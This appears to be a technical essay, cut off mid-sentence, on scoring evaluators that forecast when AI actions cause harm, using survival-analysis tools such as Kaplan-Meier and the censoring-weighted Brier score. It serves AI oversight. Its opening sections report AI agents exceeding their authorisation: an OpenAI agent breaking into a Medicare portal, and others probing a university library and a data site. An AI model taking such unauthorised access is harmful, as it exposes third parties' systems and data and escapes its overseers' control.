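# Scoring predictions of when AI actions cause harm, while many outcomes are still unknown

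## Judging a forecast of harm before the harm has had time to appear

A harm evaluator is a model or a person that forecasts the probability that an AI system's action will cause harm by each future time. The action can be a change to a company's code, a payment, or a query to someone else's server. The forecast is a curve, F(t), which gives the probability of harm by time t. The probability of no harm by then is S(t) = 1 − F(t). A forecast of "12 per cent by day 90" gives one point on the curve, and day 90 is its horizon, τ.

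AI developers and their overseers have to decide which evaluator's forecasts to trust before every outcome is known, when most actions have shown no harm yet but some of them still will. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with patients who are alive when a trial ends. They call these patients' outcomes censored and handle them with survival analysis, a branch of statistics in which heavy censoring is common. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68 to 80 per cent of the men did not die of the disease and therefore count as censored.

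Statisticians developed their methods on patients and machine parts, but the algebra also applies to AI actions if the records have the same form. Each action has a harm time T, which runs from the action to the harm and is infinite if harm never comes. It also has a censoring time C, which runs from the action to the end of its follow-up. Follow-up may end because a customer leaves, a log expires, or the analyst freezes the data on a calendar date (administrative censoring). The observed record is (Y, D), where Y is the smaller of T and C, and D is 1 if somebody saw the harm and 0 if follow-up ended first. If an action has Y = 40 and D = 0, nobody saw harm during its 40 days of follow-up, and whether harm came later is unknown.

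### Harm and the discovery of harm

The word "visible" matters, because somebody has to notice a harm before it can enter a record. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and had opened public and non-public files. The dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, a report of October 2026. The agent reached the files on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the act. (Those dates mix time zones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that draws on e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in in the early hours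 of 19 June Australian time, so that a single clock gives about 83 days.)

Suppose several parties each keep a file on this action. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the incident 18 June, which is day 0. OpenAI's security team had written it up by 12 August, according to Information Age, so OpenAI's file would have the event on day 55 at the latest. The government's file would have it on day 84, and a newspaper reader's on day 98. With a horizon of 90 days, the database, OpenAI and government files would show an event, and the reader's would not. An analyst who froze OpenAI's file on 31 July would have entered Y = 43 and D = 0, the same values as for a harmless action.

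In data of this kind, "event" often means the discovery of a harm. An evaluator can use such data if it forecasts discovery too, but the probability that someone has found a harm by day 90 cannot exceed the probability that the harm has happened by then, and it depends on who is watching. For example, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and had therefore alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. An evaluator fitted to discovery times from early summer would be badly wrong about those in October, even if the agents had become no more or less dangerous.

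Late discovery also makes D = 0 provisional. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* adds that the review will take a few more months. The same article describes two episodes from late May, revealed much later by the research lab Transluce, in which OpenAI agents probed a university library and a public data site for weaknesses. Both attempts seem to have failed, though one agent flooded the university's server with requests. Anyone who had finalized the outcomes in June would have recorded both episodes as uneventful.

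Evaluators could also dispute whether the Medicare case was a harm at all. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". If the definition of harm was left open when the forecast was made, an evaluator that counts any unauthorised access would enter a different value of D from one that counts only the loss of personal data, and no score can correct for that.

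### Eight actions, three answers

Eight invented actions are enough to show how censoring affects a simple count, the number of actions that cause harm by day 90. We assume here that harm is discovered immediately, so D = 1 marks the harm itself.

| Action | Y (days) | D | Harm by day 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| A2 | 20 | 0 | unknown |
| A3 | 30 | 1 | yes |
| A4 | 40 | 0 | unknown |
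| A5 | 60 | 1 | yes |
| A6 | 80 | 0 | unknown |
| A7 | 100 | 0 | no |
| A8 | 120 | 0 | no |

Nobody knows the state of A2, A4 and A6 on day 90. Dropping them gives a harm rate of 3/5 = 0.60, since three of the remaining five actions caused harm. Counting them as harmless gives 3/8 = 0.375. The first estimate is biased upward and the second downward, at least when C carries no information about T. To see why dropping them biases the estimate upward, let G(t) be the probability that follow-up lasts beyond day t. A harm on day t is recorded with probability G(t), but 90 days without harm are recorded only with probability G(90), which is never larger than G(t) for a harm within the 90 days. Dropping the unknowns therefore leaves too high a proportion of harms in the sample.

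In symbols, let f(t) be the density of T and let a be the integral of f(t)G(t) from 0 to 90. In large samples the first method gives

a / (a + S(90)G(90)),

and since a is at least F(90)G(90), this is at least F(90). The second method gives a itself, which is at most F(90).

The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It divides the 90 days into stages and estimates the probability that an action gets past day 10 without causing harm, then the probability that it gets past day 30 given that it got past day 10, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the estimated probability that an action causes no harm by day 90. Each stage uses every action still under follow-up at that point, so A4 counts towards the stages before day 40 but not later ones.

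| Day of a harm | Still followed | Share that gets past | S(t) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 30 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 60 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.547 |

Six actions remain on day 30, because A1 has caused its harm and A2 has dropped out. By day 60, A3 and A4 are gone too, leaving four. No action causes harm between day 60 and day 90, so S(90) stays at 0.547 and F(90) is 0.453.

A second calculation gives the same figure and shows where the extra harm comes from. Every action starts with a weight of 1. When A2 drops out on day 20, its weight is divided equally among the six remaining actions, so each now weighs 7/6. When A4 drops out on day 40, its 7/6 is divided equally among the remaining four, so each now weighs 35/24. The three harms therefore weigh 1, 1.167 and 1.458, which add up to 3.625, or 0.453 of the total weight of 8. (The censored version of the Brier score uses censoring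 weights, which work the same way.) In effect, the estimate fills in A2's missing outcome from the outcomes of the actions still being tracked on day 20, which is reasonable only if A2 resembled them.

Without that assumption, we can only conclude from the table that the true share is between 0.375 and 0.75. It is 3/8 if A2, A4 and A6 all stayed harmless through day 90, and 6/8 if all three caused harm after they dropped out.

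### What makes a score proper

An evaluator gives each action its own probability of harm, so getting the average right is not enough. A score turns one forecast and one outcome into a number, and here lower is better. The oldest of the common scores is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between q, the forecast probability of harm by day 90, and the outcome, which is 1 if the harm occurred by then and 0 if it did not.

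If the true probability is p, the score comes on average to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The evaluator can change only the second term on the right, which is zero only when q equals p. With p = 0.3, an honest forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of zero scores 0.30.

A score is proper if no forecast can beat the true probabilities on average, and strictly proper if only the true probabilities attain the best value. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows why strictness matters with a score that gives every forecast the value 42, which is proper because nothing beats the truth, but worthless. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is a natural score, but it is not even proper. If the probability of harm is 0.3, forecasting 0.3 gives an average error of 0.42, while forecasting zero gives 0.30. Forecasting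 zero beats the true probability whenever harm is possible but less likely than not, so an evaluator trained to minimize absolute error would learn to call all such actions safe.

When records are censored, the outcome is often missing, so the score must be computed from F, Y and D. The definition of a strictly proper score stays the same, except that the average is taken over the records that follow-up produces. A score that is strictly proper on complete outcomes may lose that property when it is adapted to censored ones, so each adaptation needs its own proof.

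### Truth, estimation and order

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72 per cent relied on metrics that did not match the papers' own aims, often without stating what they assumed about censoring. Part of the problem is that "a valid metric" can mean several things. It can mean that the score is proper, which means it rewards reporting the true probabilities. It can also mean that the value computed from the records estimates the value the same score would have if every outcome were known. Such an estimate is unbiased if it equals the full-data value on average, and consistent if it approaches that value as the sample grows. Finally, it can mean that the score ranks two imperfect evaluators correctly, which is usually what someone buying an evaluator wants to know, since no available evaluator gives the true probabilities.

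Dropping the unknown outcomes can make the worse forecast score better. Suppose one evaluator gives all eight actions a 0.60 probability of harm and another gives them all 0.40. On the five known outcomes, their mean Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so the first evaluator ranks higher, since lower scores are better. But if the true risk is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.453, their expected scores on complete data are 0.269 and 0.251, which reverses the ranking.

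A strictly proper score can still rank two evaluators in the wrong order. Suppose a company's agents make code changes and web requests in equal numbers. The company guarantees 90 days of follow-up for a sample of actions, 80 per cent of them code changes, and computes the ordinary Brier score on that sample alone. The score is strictly proper because nothing is censored before the horizon and the true probability scores best for either kind of action. Suppose the first evaluator is exactly right about code changes and off by 0.20 on web requests, while the second is exactly right about web requests and off by 0.15 on code changes. Over all actions, the avoidable part of the Brier score, (q − p)², averages 0.020 for the first and 0.011 for the second. In the sample, it averages 0.008 for the first and 0.018 for the second, so the sample favours the first evaluator even though the second is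 more accurate over all actions.

If an estimate is too high by the same amount for both evaluators, the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other, but a bias that depends on the forecast distorts the comparison. Zobolas and colleagues make a related distinction between a score and its estimation. They study propriety with the true distribution of C in the formula, and treat the error from estimating that distribution separately.

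Even with complete data, the right order of two evaluators depends on the score. Suppose the true risk is 0.10, and one evaluator says 0.01 while the other says 0.20. The first does better under the Brier score, with a squared error of 0.0081 against 0.0100. The second does better under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Its expected loss exceeds that of forecasting the true risk by 0.037, against 0.144 for the first. Both scores are strictly proper, but they differ in how heavily they penalize calling a one-in-ten harm a one-in-a-hundred harm, and the choice between them depends on how serious that mistake is. Someone therefore has to choose a score before there is a right order, and a version of that score for censored data works if it reproduces the order the score would give on full data.

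### When only the ranking counts

Some statistics depend only on the order of the forecast probabilities. They measure how often, in a pair of actions, the one with the higher forecast turned out worse. No such statistic can be strictly proper for probabilities, because an evaluator that halves all its forecasts keeps the same ranking and so gets the same result.

A ranking statistic can still have the weaker property that no ordering scores better on average than the ordering by true risk. This holds for harm by a fixed horizon. Suppose two unrelated actions have true risks of 0.30 and 0.10 of causing harm by day 90, and the pair counts only if exactly one of them does. The probability that only the riskier action causes harm is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that only the safer one does is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, so ranking the riskier action higher is correct more often. The difference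 between these two probabilities always equals the difference between the two risks, so the argument applies to every pair, and the ordering by true risk gets the most pairs right on average.

Whether a statistic is proper depends on what it is used to assess. Concordance indices compare the order in which harms occur, and the action more likely to cause harm first may not be the one more likely to cause harm by day 90. Lillelund and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Blanche and colleagues on this point, state that none of the common concordance indices is proper when the evaluator ranks actions by predicted risk at a fixed horizon.

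### Why follow-up ends

Every method that fills in missing outcomes assumes something about the reasons for which they went missing. The simplest assumption is independent censoring: C carries no information about T. If a company freezes its data on 1 October, an action of 18 June gets 105 days of follow-up whether it was dangerous or not, and as long as the company's agents do not become more or less dangerous over the months, independence holds. Lillelund and colleagues point out that the Kaplan-Meier estimate needs an assumption of this kind. (They call it "random" censoring and keep "independent" for the conditional version that comes next; the vocabulary varies from paper to paper and is worth checking each time.)

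Censoring is conditionally independent if, among actions with the same recorded features, the censoring time C carries no information about the time to harm T. For example, web requests might cause harm quickly and have logs that expire quickly, while code changes are slower in both respects. Within each kind of action, the length of follow-up may be unrelated to when harm occurs, but when the two kinds are pooled, shorter follow-up is associated with earlier harm.

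Zobolas and colleagues note that neither assumption implies the other, so the conditional assumption is not necessarily safer. For example, suppose that actions touching a live system are riskier, that customers on a premium contract get longer follow-up, and that the type of contract is unrelated to whether an action touches a live system. Length of follow-up (C) and time to harm (T) are then independent overall. But suppose the only recorded feature is a flag that is set if the action touches a live system or the customer has a premium contract. Among flagged actions, those without a premium contract must have touched a live system, so short follow-up is a sign of high risk.

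Zobolas and colleagues assume plain independence, which simplifies the analysis of the scores but does not fit follow-up that varies with the kind of action. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) assume conditional independence, which allows follow-up to vary with recorded features. Their guarantee then requires the correct distribution of C for each combination of features, which in practice has to be estimated.

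Censoring is dependent if C carries information about T even among actions with the same recorded features. An operator may stop watching actions that she privately considers safe, or an intruder may delete the logs of actions that went wrong. An overseer who halts an action because it looked dangerous ends the follow-up and also changes the outcome. In the table of eight actions, the share of harmful actions is 0.375 if the operator stopped watching A2, A4 and A6 and was right that they were safe, but it may be 0.75 if an intruder deleted those three logs. The table would look the same in both cases. Jonkers and colleagues state that when an unrecorded factor affects both T and C, the distortion cannot in general be worked out from the records alone. Estimating it requires outside evidence, such as tracing a sample of the lost actions to find out what happened.

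Conditional independence must be paired with positivity, the condition that every kind of action has some chance of still being under follow-up at the horizon. If all logs of web requests expire after 30 days, no web request can be confirmed harmless for 90 days, and any harm that one causes on day 50 will go unrecorded. The missing outcomes of web requests can then be filled in only from the outcomes of code changes. A very small chance of follow-up technically satisfies positivity but helps little in practice. If only one web request in a hundred stays under follow-up, its outcome has to represent all hundred, and the estimate depends on very few observations.

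### Beyond the longest follow-up

Positivity can also fail for every kind of action, when the forecast horizon is longer than the longest possible follow-up, L. Take two forecasts that agree up to day L and differ afterwards, and suppose the first is true in one world and the second is true in another, with the same follow-up in both. Any harm after day L is recorded as Y = C and D = 0 in either world. The two worlds therefore produce the same records with the same probabilities, so each forecast has the same average score in both. A strictly proper score would have to favour the first forecast in the first world and the second forecast in the second, which no function of the records can do.

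Jonkers and colleagues point out that in medicine, when follow-up stops at two years, an estimate of five-year risk rests on extrapolation. The longest follow-up among the eight actions is 120 days. One evaluator might say that half of all actions cause harm by day 120 and that the rest never will. Another might agree about day 120 but expect 90 per cent to have caused harm within a year. An insurer would care most about their disagreement over A7 and A8, but the table contains no evidence about it. A score for day 365 may still differ between the two evaluators, but the difference would come from what the score's designer assumed about the period after day 120.

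## The Brier score with censoring weights

In 1999 Erika Graf, Claudia Schmoor, Willi Sauerbrei and Martin Schumacher published a version of the Brier score for censored records. It skips actions whose outcome at the horizon τ is unknown and gives extra weight to the known ones to compensate. Zobolas and colleagues trace most weighted scores for censored data back to that paper and describe this score and its integrated form as by far the most widely used.

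If q is the forecast probability of harm by τ, one action scores

- (1 − q)² / G(Y) if somebody saw harm by τ (Y ≤ τ and D = 1),
- q² / G(τ) if it was still under follow-up without harm at τ (Y > τ),
- 0 if follow-up ended earlier without harm (Y ≤ τ and D = 0).

The evaluator's score is the average over all n actions, including those that score 0 because their outcome is unknown.

Suppose that 80 per cent of actions are still under follow-up on day 30 and 50 per cent on day 90. The records then contain four of every five harms that occur on day 30, so each recorded harm gets a weight of 1.25. Only one of every two actions that get through 90 days without harm is confirmed harmless, so each confirmed action gets a weight of 2. Dropping the unknown outcomes would make harms look too common, and the larger weight on confirmed harmless actions corrects this.

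### The expected score, line by line

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, write out the expectation for a known G. Take a single action with true probability of harm F(τ), and treat q as a fixed number. Only the first two cases contribute, so the expected score is

(1 − q)² × E[ 1{T ≤ τ, T ≤ C} / G(T) ] + q² × P(T > τ, C > τ) / G(τ),

where the expression 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it does not. If C is independent of T, a harm on day t enters the records with probability G(t), and the probability of getting past τ with both clocks still running is S(τ)G(τ). The expected score becomes

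(1 − q)² × ∫ f(t) G(t) / G(t) dt + q² × S(τ) G(τ) / G(τ),

with the integral running from 0 to τ. Every G cancels, which leaves

(1 − q)² F(τ) + q² S(τ) = F(τ) S(τ) + (q − F(τ))².

This is the expected Brier score for complete outcomes, so the weighted score is strictly proper at τ and an unbiased estimate of the full-data score. With the true G and a horizon fixed in advance, the average is unbiased for any number of actions, though it is far noisier over ten actions than over ten thousand.

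(Strictly, the weight of a harm on day t should use P(C ≥ t), the probability that follow-up had not ended before that day. Kvamme and Borgan adopt the usual convention that a harm on the very day follow-up ends counts as seen. The difference matters only when many records share a date.)

The derivation is for one action, so G has to be the follow-up probability for that action. Using a single curve for all actions is right only if all kinds of action have the same follow-up probabilities. A later section covers the case where they differ.

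The last condition is that G(τ) is above zero, and Kvamme and Borgan show what goes wrong without it. Suppose an analyst freezes the data on 1 October and knows the date of every action. An action that took place 60 days earlier has C = 60 for certain, so its G is 1 before day 60 and 0 from then on. If the analyst uses those values for a 90-day horizon, the action scores (1 − q)² if it causes harm within its 60 days and 0 if it does not. A forecast of certain harm therefore always scores 0, the best possible score, for this action and every other action less than 90 days old.

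Analysts avoid this by estimating a single G for all the actions. If the actions are spread evenly over the 180 days before the freeze, half are more than 90 days old at the freeze, so G(90) is 0.5. The older actions represent the younger ones, which is reasonable as long as the danger of an action does not depend on its date.

### Scoring two evaluators on eight actions

Graf and her colleagues estimated G with the Kaplan-Meier method, and Kvamme and Borgan report that this is still the usual choice. G is calculated the same way as S(90) was for the eight actions, except that the end of follow-up is now the event, and an action drops out of the count when it causes harm.

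| Day on which follow-up ends | Still followed | Share that continues | G(t) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.857 |
| 40 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.686 |
| 80 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.457 |

G(90) is therefore 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 16/35. Dividing 1 by G gives the harms of A1, A3 and A5 weights of 1, 7/6 and 35/24. These are the same weights as when each lost action's weight was split equally among the remaining actions. A7 and A8, the two actions known to be harmless on day 90, each have weight 35/16, and A2, A4 and A6 have weight 0.

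The eight weights again add up to 8. If an evaluator had to give all eight actions the same probability, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, 0.453, would get the best score.

Now take two invented evaluators, Alder and Birch, who give each action its own probability. Alder is generally the more alarmed.

| Action | Outcome by day 90 | Weight | Alder's q | Birch's q | Alder's weighted error | Birch's weighted error |
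|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | harm | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| A3 | harm | 7/6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.292 |
| A5 | harm | 35/24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.233 | 0.525 |
| A7 | no harm | 35/16 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.547 | 0.088 |
| A8 | no harm | 35/16 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.022 |
| A2, A4, A6 | unknown | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Alder's weighted errors add up to 1.275 and Birch's to 1.086. Dividing by 8 gives 0.159 for Alder and 0.136 for Birch, so Birch scores better. Without weights, Alder scores better on the five known outcomes, with 0.140 against Birch's 0.164. The weights reverse the order because they count A7 and A8 more than twice, and Birch did much better on those two.

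The forecasts for A2, A4 and A6 have no effect on either score, so the totals in the table would be the same even if Birch had given all three a probability of 0.99. An evaluator can't use this to game the score, because nobody knows at the time of the forecast which actions will drop out of follow-up. But a sample's weighted score can differ a good deal from its full-data score, and eight actions are too few to rely on. Suppose A2 caused harm on day 50, unseen, and A4 and A6 stayed harmless. With all eight outcomes known, Alder would be narrowly ahead, scoring 0.181 to Birch's 0.186.

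Kvamme and Borgan note that the weights add up to n when the Kaplan-Meier estimate of G comes from the same data that are being scored. With any other estimate of G, their sum can differ from n, and the score can then exceed 1. They therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. They also cap the weights, for instance at 100, which introduces a little bias but prevents any single action from dominating the result.

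### Scoring the whole curve

A score for day 90 doesn't measure the accuracy of the evaluator's forecast for day 30. Graf and her colleagues therefore also proposed an integrated score, which adds up the weighted Brier score over every horizon from 0 to an upper limit u. Many analysts divide the result by u to get an average. The expected score at each horizon is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability, so the expected integrated score is smallest when the forecast curve is right at every horizon up to u. The integrated score doesn't measure the curve's accuracy after u.

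The integrated score uses records that the single-horizon score discards. A4 has zero weight at day 90, but it was followed for 40 days without harm, so it contributes to the score at every horizon up to day 40. A harmful action contributes at horizons both before and after its harm. A3 caused harm on day 30, so a low forecast scores well at horizons before day 30 and a high forecast scores well from day 30 on.

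The upper limit of the integral determines which of an evaluator's mistakes count. Suppose Birch overlooks a burst of harms on day 10, so Birch's forecasts are 0.05 too low until day 60 and correct at all other times. Alder's forecasts are correct until day 60 and 0.10 too high from then on. The avoidable part of the integrated score is the squared error added up over the days. For Birch that is 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125 with any limit past day 60. For Alder it is 0.10 if the integral stops at day 70 and 0.30 if it stops at day 90, so Alder does better than Birch with the first limit but worse with the second. Both rankings are correct for their limits, so the choice of limit has to be based on the decision the forecasts are for.

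The other effect comes from thin data late in follow-up. Among the eight actions, G falls to 8/35 after day 100. Between day 100 and day 120, A8 is the only action still under observation, and it carries a weight of 4.375, more than half of the total. After day 120, no action is under observation. The three harms keep their weights, but no record penalizes a high forecast, so the best forecast is again certain harm. An integral that runs past the end of follow-up favors forecasts of certain harm on every extra day. Zobolas and colleagues recommend stopping the integral at about the 80th or 90th percentile of the observed times, in line with earlier advice.

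They also compared the single-horizon and integrated scores in a simulation with known true curves. They fitted nine models, from a correctly specified one to a Kaplan-Meier curve that ignored all features, and scored them on 100 test sets of 1,000 records each. The integrated score rose fairly steadily with the distance between a model's curves and the true ones. The models' single-horizon scores overlapped heavily, especially when about 64 per cent of the records were censored. This difference is not surprising, because the researchers measured distance over the whole curve, and a model can be close at one time and far off at others. The result is a reason to prefer the integrated score when the whole curve matters, but it is less relevant to an overseer who acts only on the 90-day risk.

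### Actions that never cause harm

Most AI actions never cause any harm, so their T is infinite. According to Zobolas and colleagues, this can make the score improper. Their result concerns data in which some actions never cause harm and some never leave follow-up. Let ε be the probability that neither happens. They derive the expected score

(1 − q)² F(τ) + q² (S(τ) − ε / G(τ)),

which differs from the earlier result by the term with ε. Its minimum is not at the truth. The forecast probability of no harm that does best is

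(S(τ) − ε / G(τ)) / (1 − ε / G(τ)),

which is too low. Put in terms of harm, the best forecast is the true F(τ) divided by 1 − ε/G(τ). The integrated score inherits the problem from the single-horizon score. They stress that knowing G exactly would not help, since in their view the fault lies in the score itself, and they advise against the single-horizon version, above all at late horizons.

If this claim is right, the score is useless for most AI data. Imagine 1,000 actions, of which 100 cause harm around day 30 and 900 never do. Half of the actions, chosen at random, drop out of follow-up on the first day, and the rest stay under observation indefinitely. Then S(90) is 0.9, G(90) is 0.5, and ε is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The formula gives (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0 as the probability of no harm that scores best. An evaluator would therefore get the best score by predicting that every action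 is certain to cause harm, although only one in ten does.

Of the 500 actions that remain under follow-up, 50 cause harm and 450 are still harmless on day 90. Each has a weight of 2, so the weighted totals are 100 harms and 900 harmless actions. The best single forecast is therefore 0.10, which is correct. Certain harm would be the best forecast only if the 450 harmless actions were left out.

The formula leaves out records in which neither harm nor the end of follow-up ever occurs. The omission comes from Proposition 3.3, which Zobolas and colleagues use to calculate the expected value of any score. The proposition integrates over all finite times t, counting only harms seen at t and follow-up that ends at t. In their proof for a different score, they note that the same integral adds up to 1 − ε instead of 1, and they identify ε as the probability that neither event occurs in finite time.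 Their derivation for the Brier score has no term for that remainder.

What follows is our own calculation and not a published correction. Under independent censoring, the probability that an action is harmless and under follow-up at τ is

P(Y > τ) = S(τ) G(τ).

The integral over finite times after τ captures only S(τ)G(τ) − ε of this. Each of the missing records has Y > τ, so by Graf's formula it scores q² / G(τ), and together they add ε q² / G(τ) to the expected score. That is exactly the amount by which the two results differ. With these records included, the second part of the expected score is

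q² × P(Y > τ) / G(τ) = q² S(τ),

the ε term vanishes, and the true forecast is again the best one.

The objection fails even though real follow-up always ends. An action still open on the day of the freeze gets its age on that day as Y and a D of 0. If it is older than τ, it counts as harmless at τ, just as it would with an infinite Y. In the algebra, the freeze puts positive probability on a single value of C, and an integral over a smooth density of C leaves out that probability in the same way.

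Jonkers and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, and only then compare the two. Suppose the follow-up of an action ends on day c. If c is no later than τ, the action scores 0, because the record does not cover the whole period up to τ. If c is later than τ, the action gets the ordinary Brier score. When harm comes before follow-up ends, c is unknown, so they average over its possible values. Given that follow-up lasted until Y, the probability that it would have lasted past τ is G(τ)/G(Y). The result is Graf's score multiplied by G(τ), which does not depend on the forecast. They prove that this score is proper under conditionally independent censoring, and that only the true F(τ) minimizes the expected score wherever P(C > τ) is above zero.

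They set up the theory for finite T, but at a given τ their argument depends only on whether harm occurred by τ. An action that causes harm only after τ therefore counts the same as one that never does. On this point Jonkers and colleagues have the stronger position in the disagreement: a large share of actions that never cause harm does not make the weighted Brier score improper.

The formula with ε does describe a data set that is missing its open cases. A company might write a line in its incident log only when it closes a case, either because harm has come to light or because the customer has left. Actions still running without trouble would then have no line. If we score the evaluators on that log with the true G, the alarmist wins for the reason that Zobolas and colleagues give.

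Software can cause the same loss. survival-org's *Benchmark results analysis* (2024), a web page with results from an earlier stage of the work by Zobolas and colleagues, compares the integrated score with a re-weighted alternative on 26 real data sets. According to the page, the calculation for four of them excluded censored records that lasted beyond the upper limit of the integral, so only records with an event contributed. No forecast can then score better at the upper limit than a forecast of certain harm, because the records that would have counted against it have been excluded. The page does not show that the later simulations had this defect, but anyone who scores evaluators with a standard package should check how it handles records that last beyond the limit.

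### What the simulations show

Zobolas and colleagues also report simulations in which a wrong forecast beats the true one. In each run, they drew the true distribution of T, the distribution of C and a candidate forecast at random from the Weibull distributions, a flexible family, and scored both the truth and the candidate. They did 10,000 runs for each of several sample sizes. A run counted as a violation if the candidate beat the truth by more than 0.0001 on average and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay above zero. The evaluation times were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the observed times Y in the sample. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation when they computed the weights from the true G.

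| Sample size | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using an estimated G gave similar results, with 43.2 per cent instead of 44.6 in the first cell. The candidate's winning margins were small, averaging 0.006 at the 10th percentile with ten records and 0.015 at the 90th.

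In these simulations every action eventually causes harm or leaves follow-up, so ε is zero in theory. The researchers argue that a small sample behaves as if ε were positive, because its longest observation may end while S and G are both still well above zero. They put the product of S and G at roughly 0.1 to 0.02 for samples of 10 to 50 records, and their plot shows the bias growing with this product. But they calculated the plotted bias from their own formula, using the simulated values, so the plot cannot confirm the formula.

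The explanation also conflicts with the derivation from Kvamme and Borgan. With the true G and a fixed horizon, the score is unbiased at any sample size, because the longest observation is weighted like any other record. The formula with ε gives almost no bias at early times, but the highest rate in the table, by far, is at the earliest time.

A more likely cause is that the evaluation time depends on the sample. This is an inference, but a small example without censoring shows how it could happen. Suppose ten actions all cause harm within a year, at times spread evenly over it. R, the programming language that the researchers used, by default puts the 10th percentile of ten values nine tenths of the way from the smallest to the second smallest. Exactly one of the ten harms has therefore occurred by the evaluation time in every sample. The observed rate is always 0.10, but the true probability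 of harm by that time is 0.173 on average. A false forecast that spreads the harms over two years, and so gives each action half its true risk, gets a better (lower) average score than the true forecast, 0.093 against 0.107. This happens with complete outcomes, so neither censoring nor ε can be the cause. If the evaluation time had been fixed in advance at day 63, the true forecast would have scored better.

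The same reasoning predicts the order of the first row. With ten records, the observed rate at the 90th percentile is always 0.90, while the true probability averages 0.827, so the score favours forecasts that are too high. At the median the two averages agree, and the rate of violations is the lowest of the three. The pattern does not fully hold in the larger samples, where differences in the weights probably matter too.

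The counts are still puzzling given the published description, in which each run averages over 1,000 different random worlds, each with its own random candidate. Most of those candidates would be badly wrong, and their errors should swamp a bias of a few thousandths in every run. The counts are easier to understand if each run instead used one world and one candidate and drew 1,000 samples from that world. Violations would then occur in runs where the candidate happened to be close to the truth, though this too is an inference.

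Zobolas and colleagues added a simulation with administrative censoring, which is closer to the situation of an AI developer who freezes the records on a given day. They ended all follow-up at the time by which 80 per cent of the events would have occurred. At the 90th percentile of the observed times, 6.35 per cent of the runs showed a violation even with 10,000 records, and the candidate scored better by about 0.027 on average. They take this as evidence that the problem ε causes persists when follow-up has a fixed end.

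But the 90th percentile can fall exactly on the cut-off. At the cut-off, 20 per cent of the actions have not yet caused harm. If more than half of those are still under follow-up, more than 10 per cent of all records end at the cut-off, so the 90th percentile is the cut-off and no record has Y > τ. The open cases, which have Y = τ and D = 0, then add nothing to the score, and only the harms count. This is the failure that Kvamme and Borgan describe for G = 0.

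The size of the violations fits this account. When only the harms count, the expected score is 0.8 × (1 − q)². The true forecast at the cut-off is 0.8, which scores 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. A forecast of 0.95 scores 0.002, which is better by 0.030. No forecast can beat the true one by more than 0.032, and the reported average of 0.027 is just below that limit. If each run did keep one world and one candidate, we would expect violations of about this size wherever the candidate gave a clearly higher probability of harm than the true forecast. With an evaluation time slightly before the cut-off, the open cases would have counted as confirmed harmless, and the true forecast would have scored better on average.

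Zobolas and colleagues conclude that, despite the violations, earlier studies that used the integrated score remain largely trustworthy if the integral stops early enough and the test set has at least 50 to 100 records. On the 26 real data sets, the integrated score and its re-weighted alternative had an average correlation of about 0.97 and typically differed by 0.007.

A developer with a log of agent actions can easily avoid two of these problems. The developer should fix the horizon τ before anyone looks at the outcomes, and should choose one short enough that a fair number of actions are older than τ on the day of the freeze. For example, a log with 100 days of history can support a score for day 60 but hardly one for day 99.

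When harm is rare, the Brier score barely penalises an evaluator for ignoring the risk, even without censoring. If an action has a 1 per cent risk of causing harm, an evaluator that predicts no risk scores only 0.01² = 0.0001 worse on average than one that gives the true risk. Zobolas and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0001 too, to ignore differences too small to matter in practice.

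## Log loss and other scores for censored outcomes

Log loss is much harsher than the Brier score on an evaluator that ignores a rare risk: a single harm that the evaluator had called impossible makes its score infinite. The version for censored records has two cases. Let f̂(t) be the density of harm that the evaluator forecasts for day t, and Ŝ(t) its forecast probability of no harm by then. One action scores

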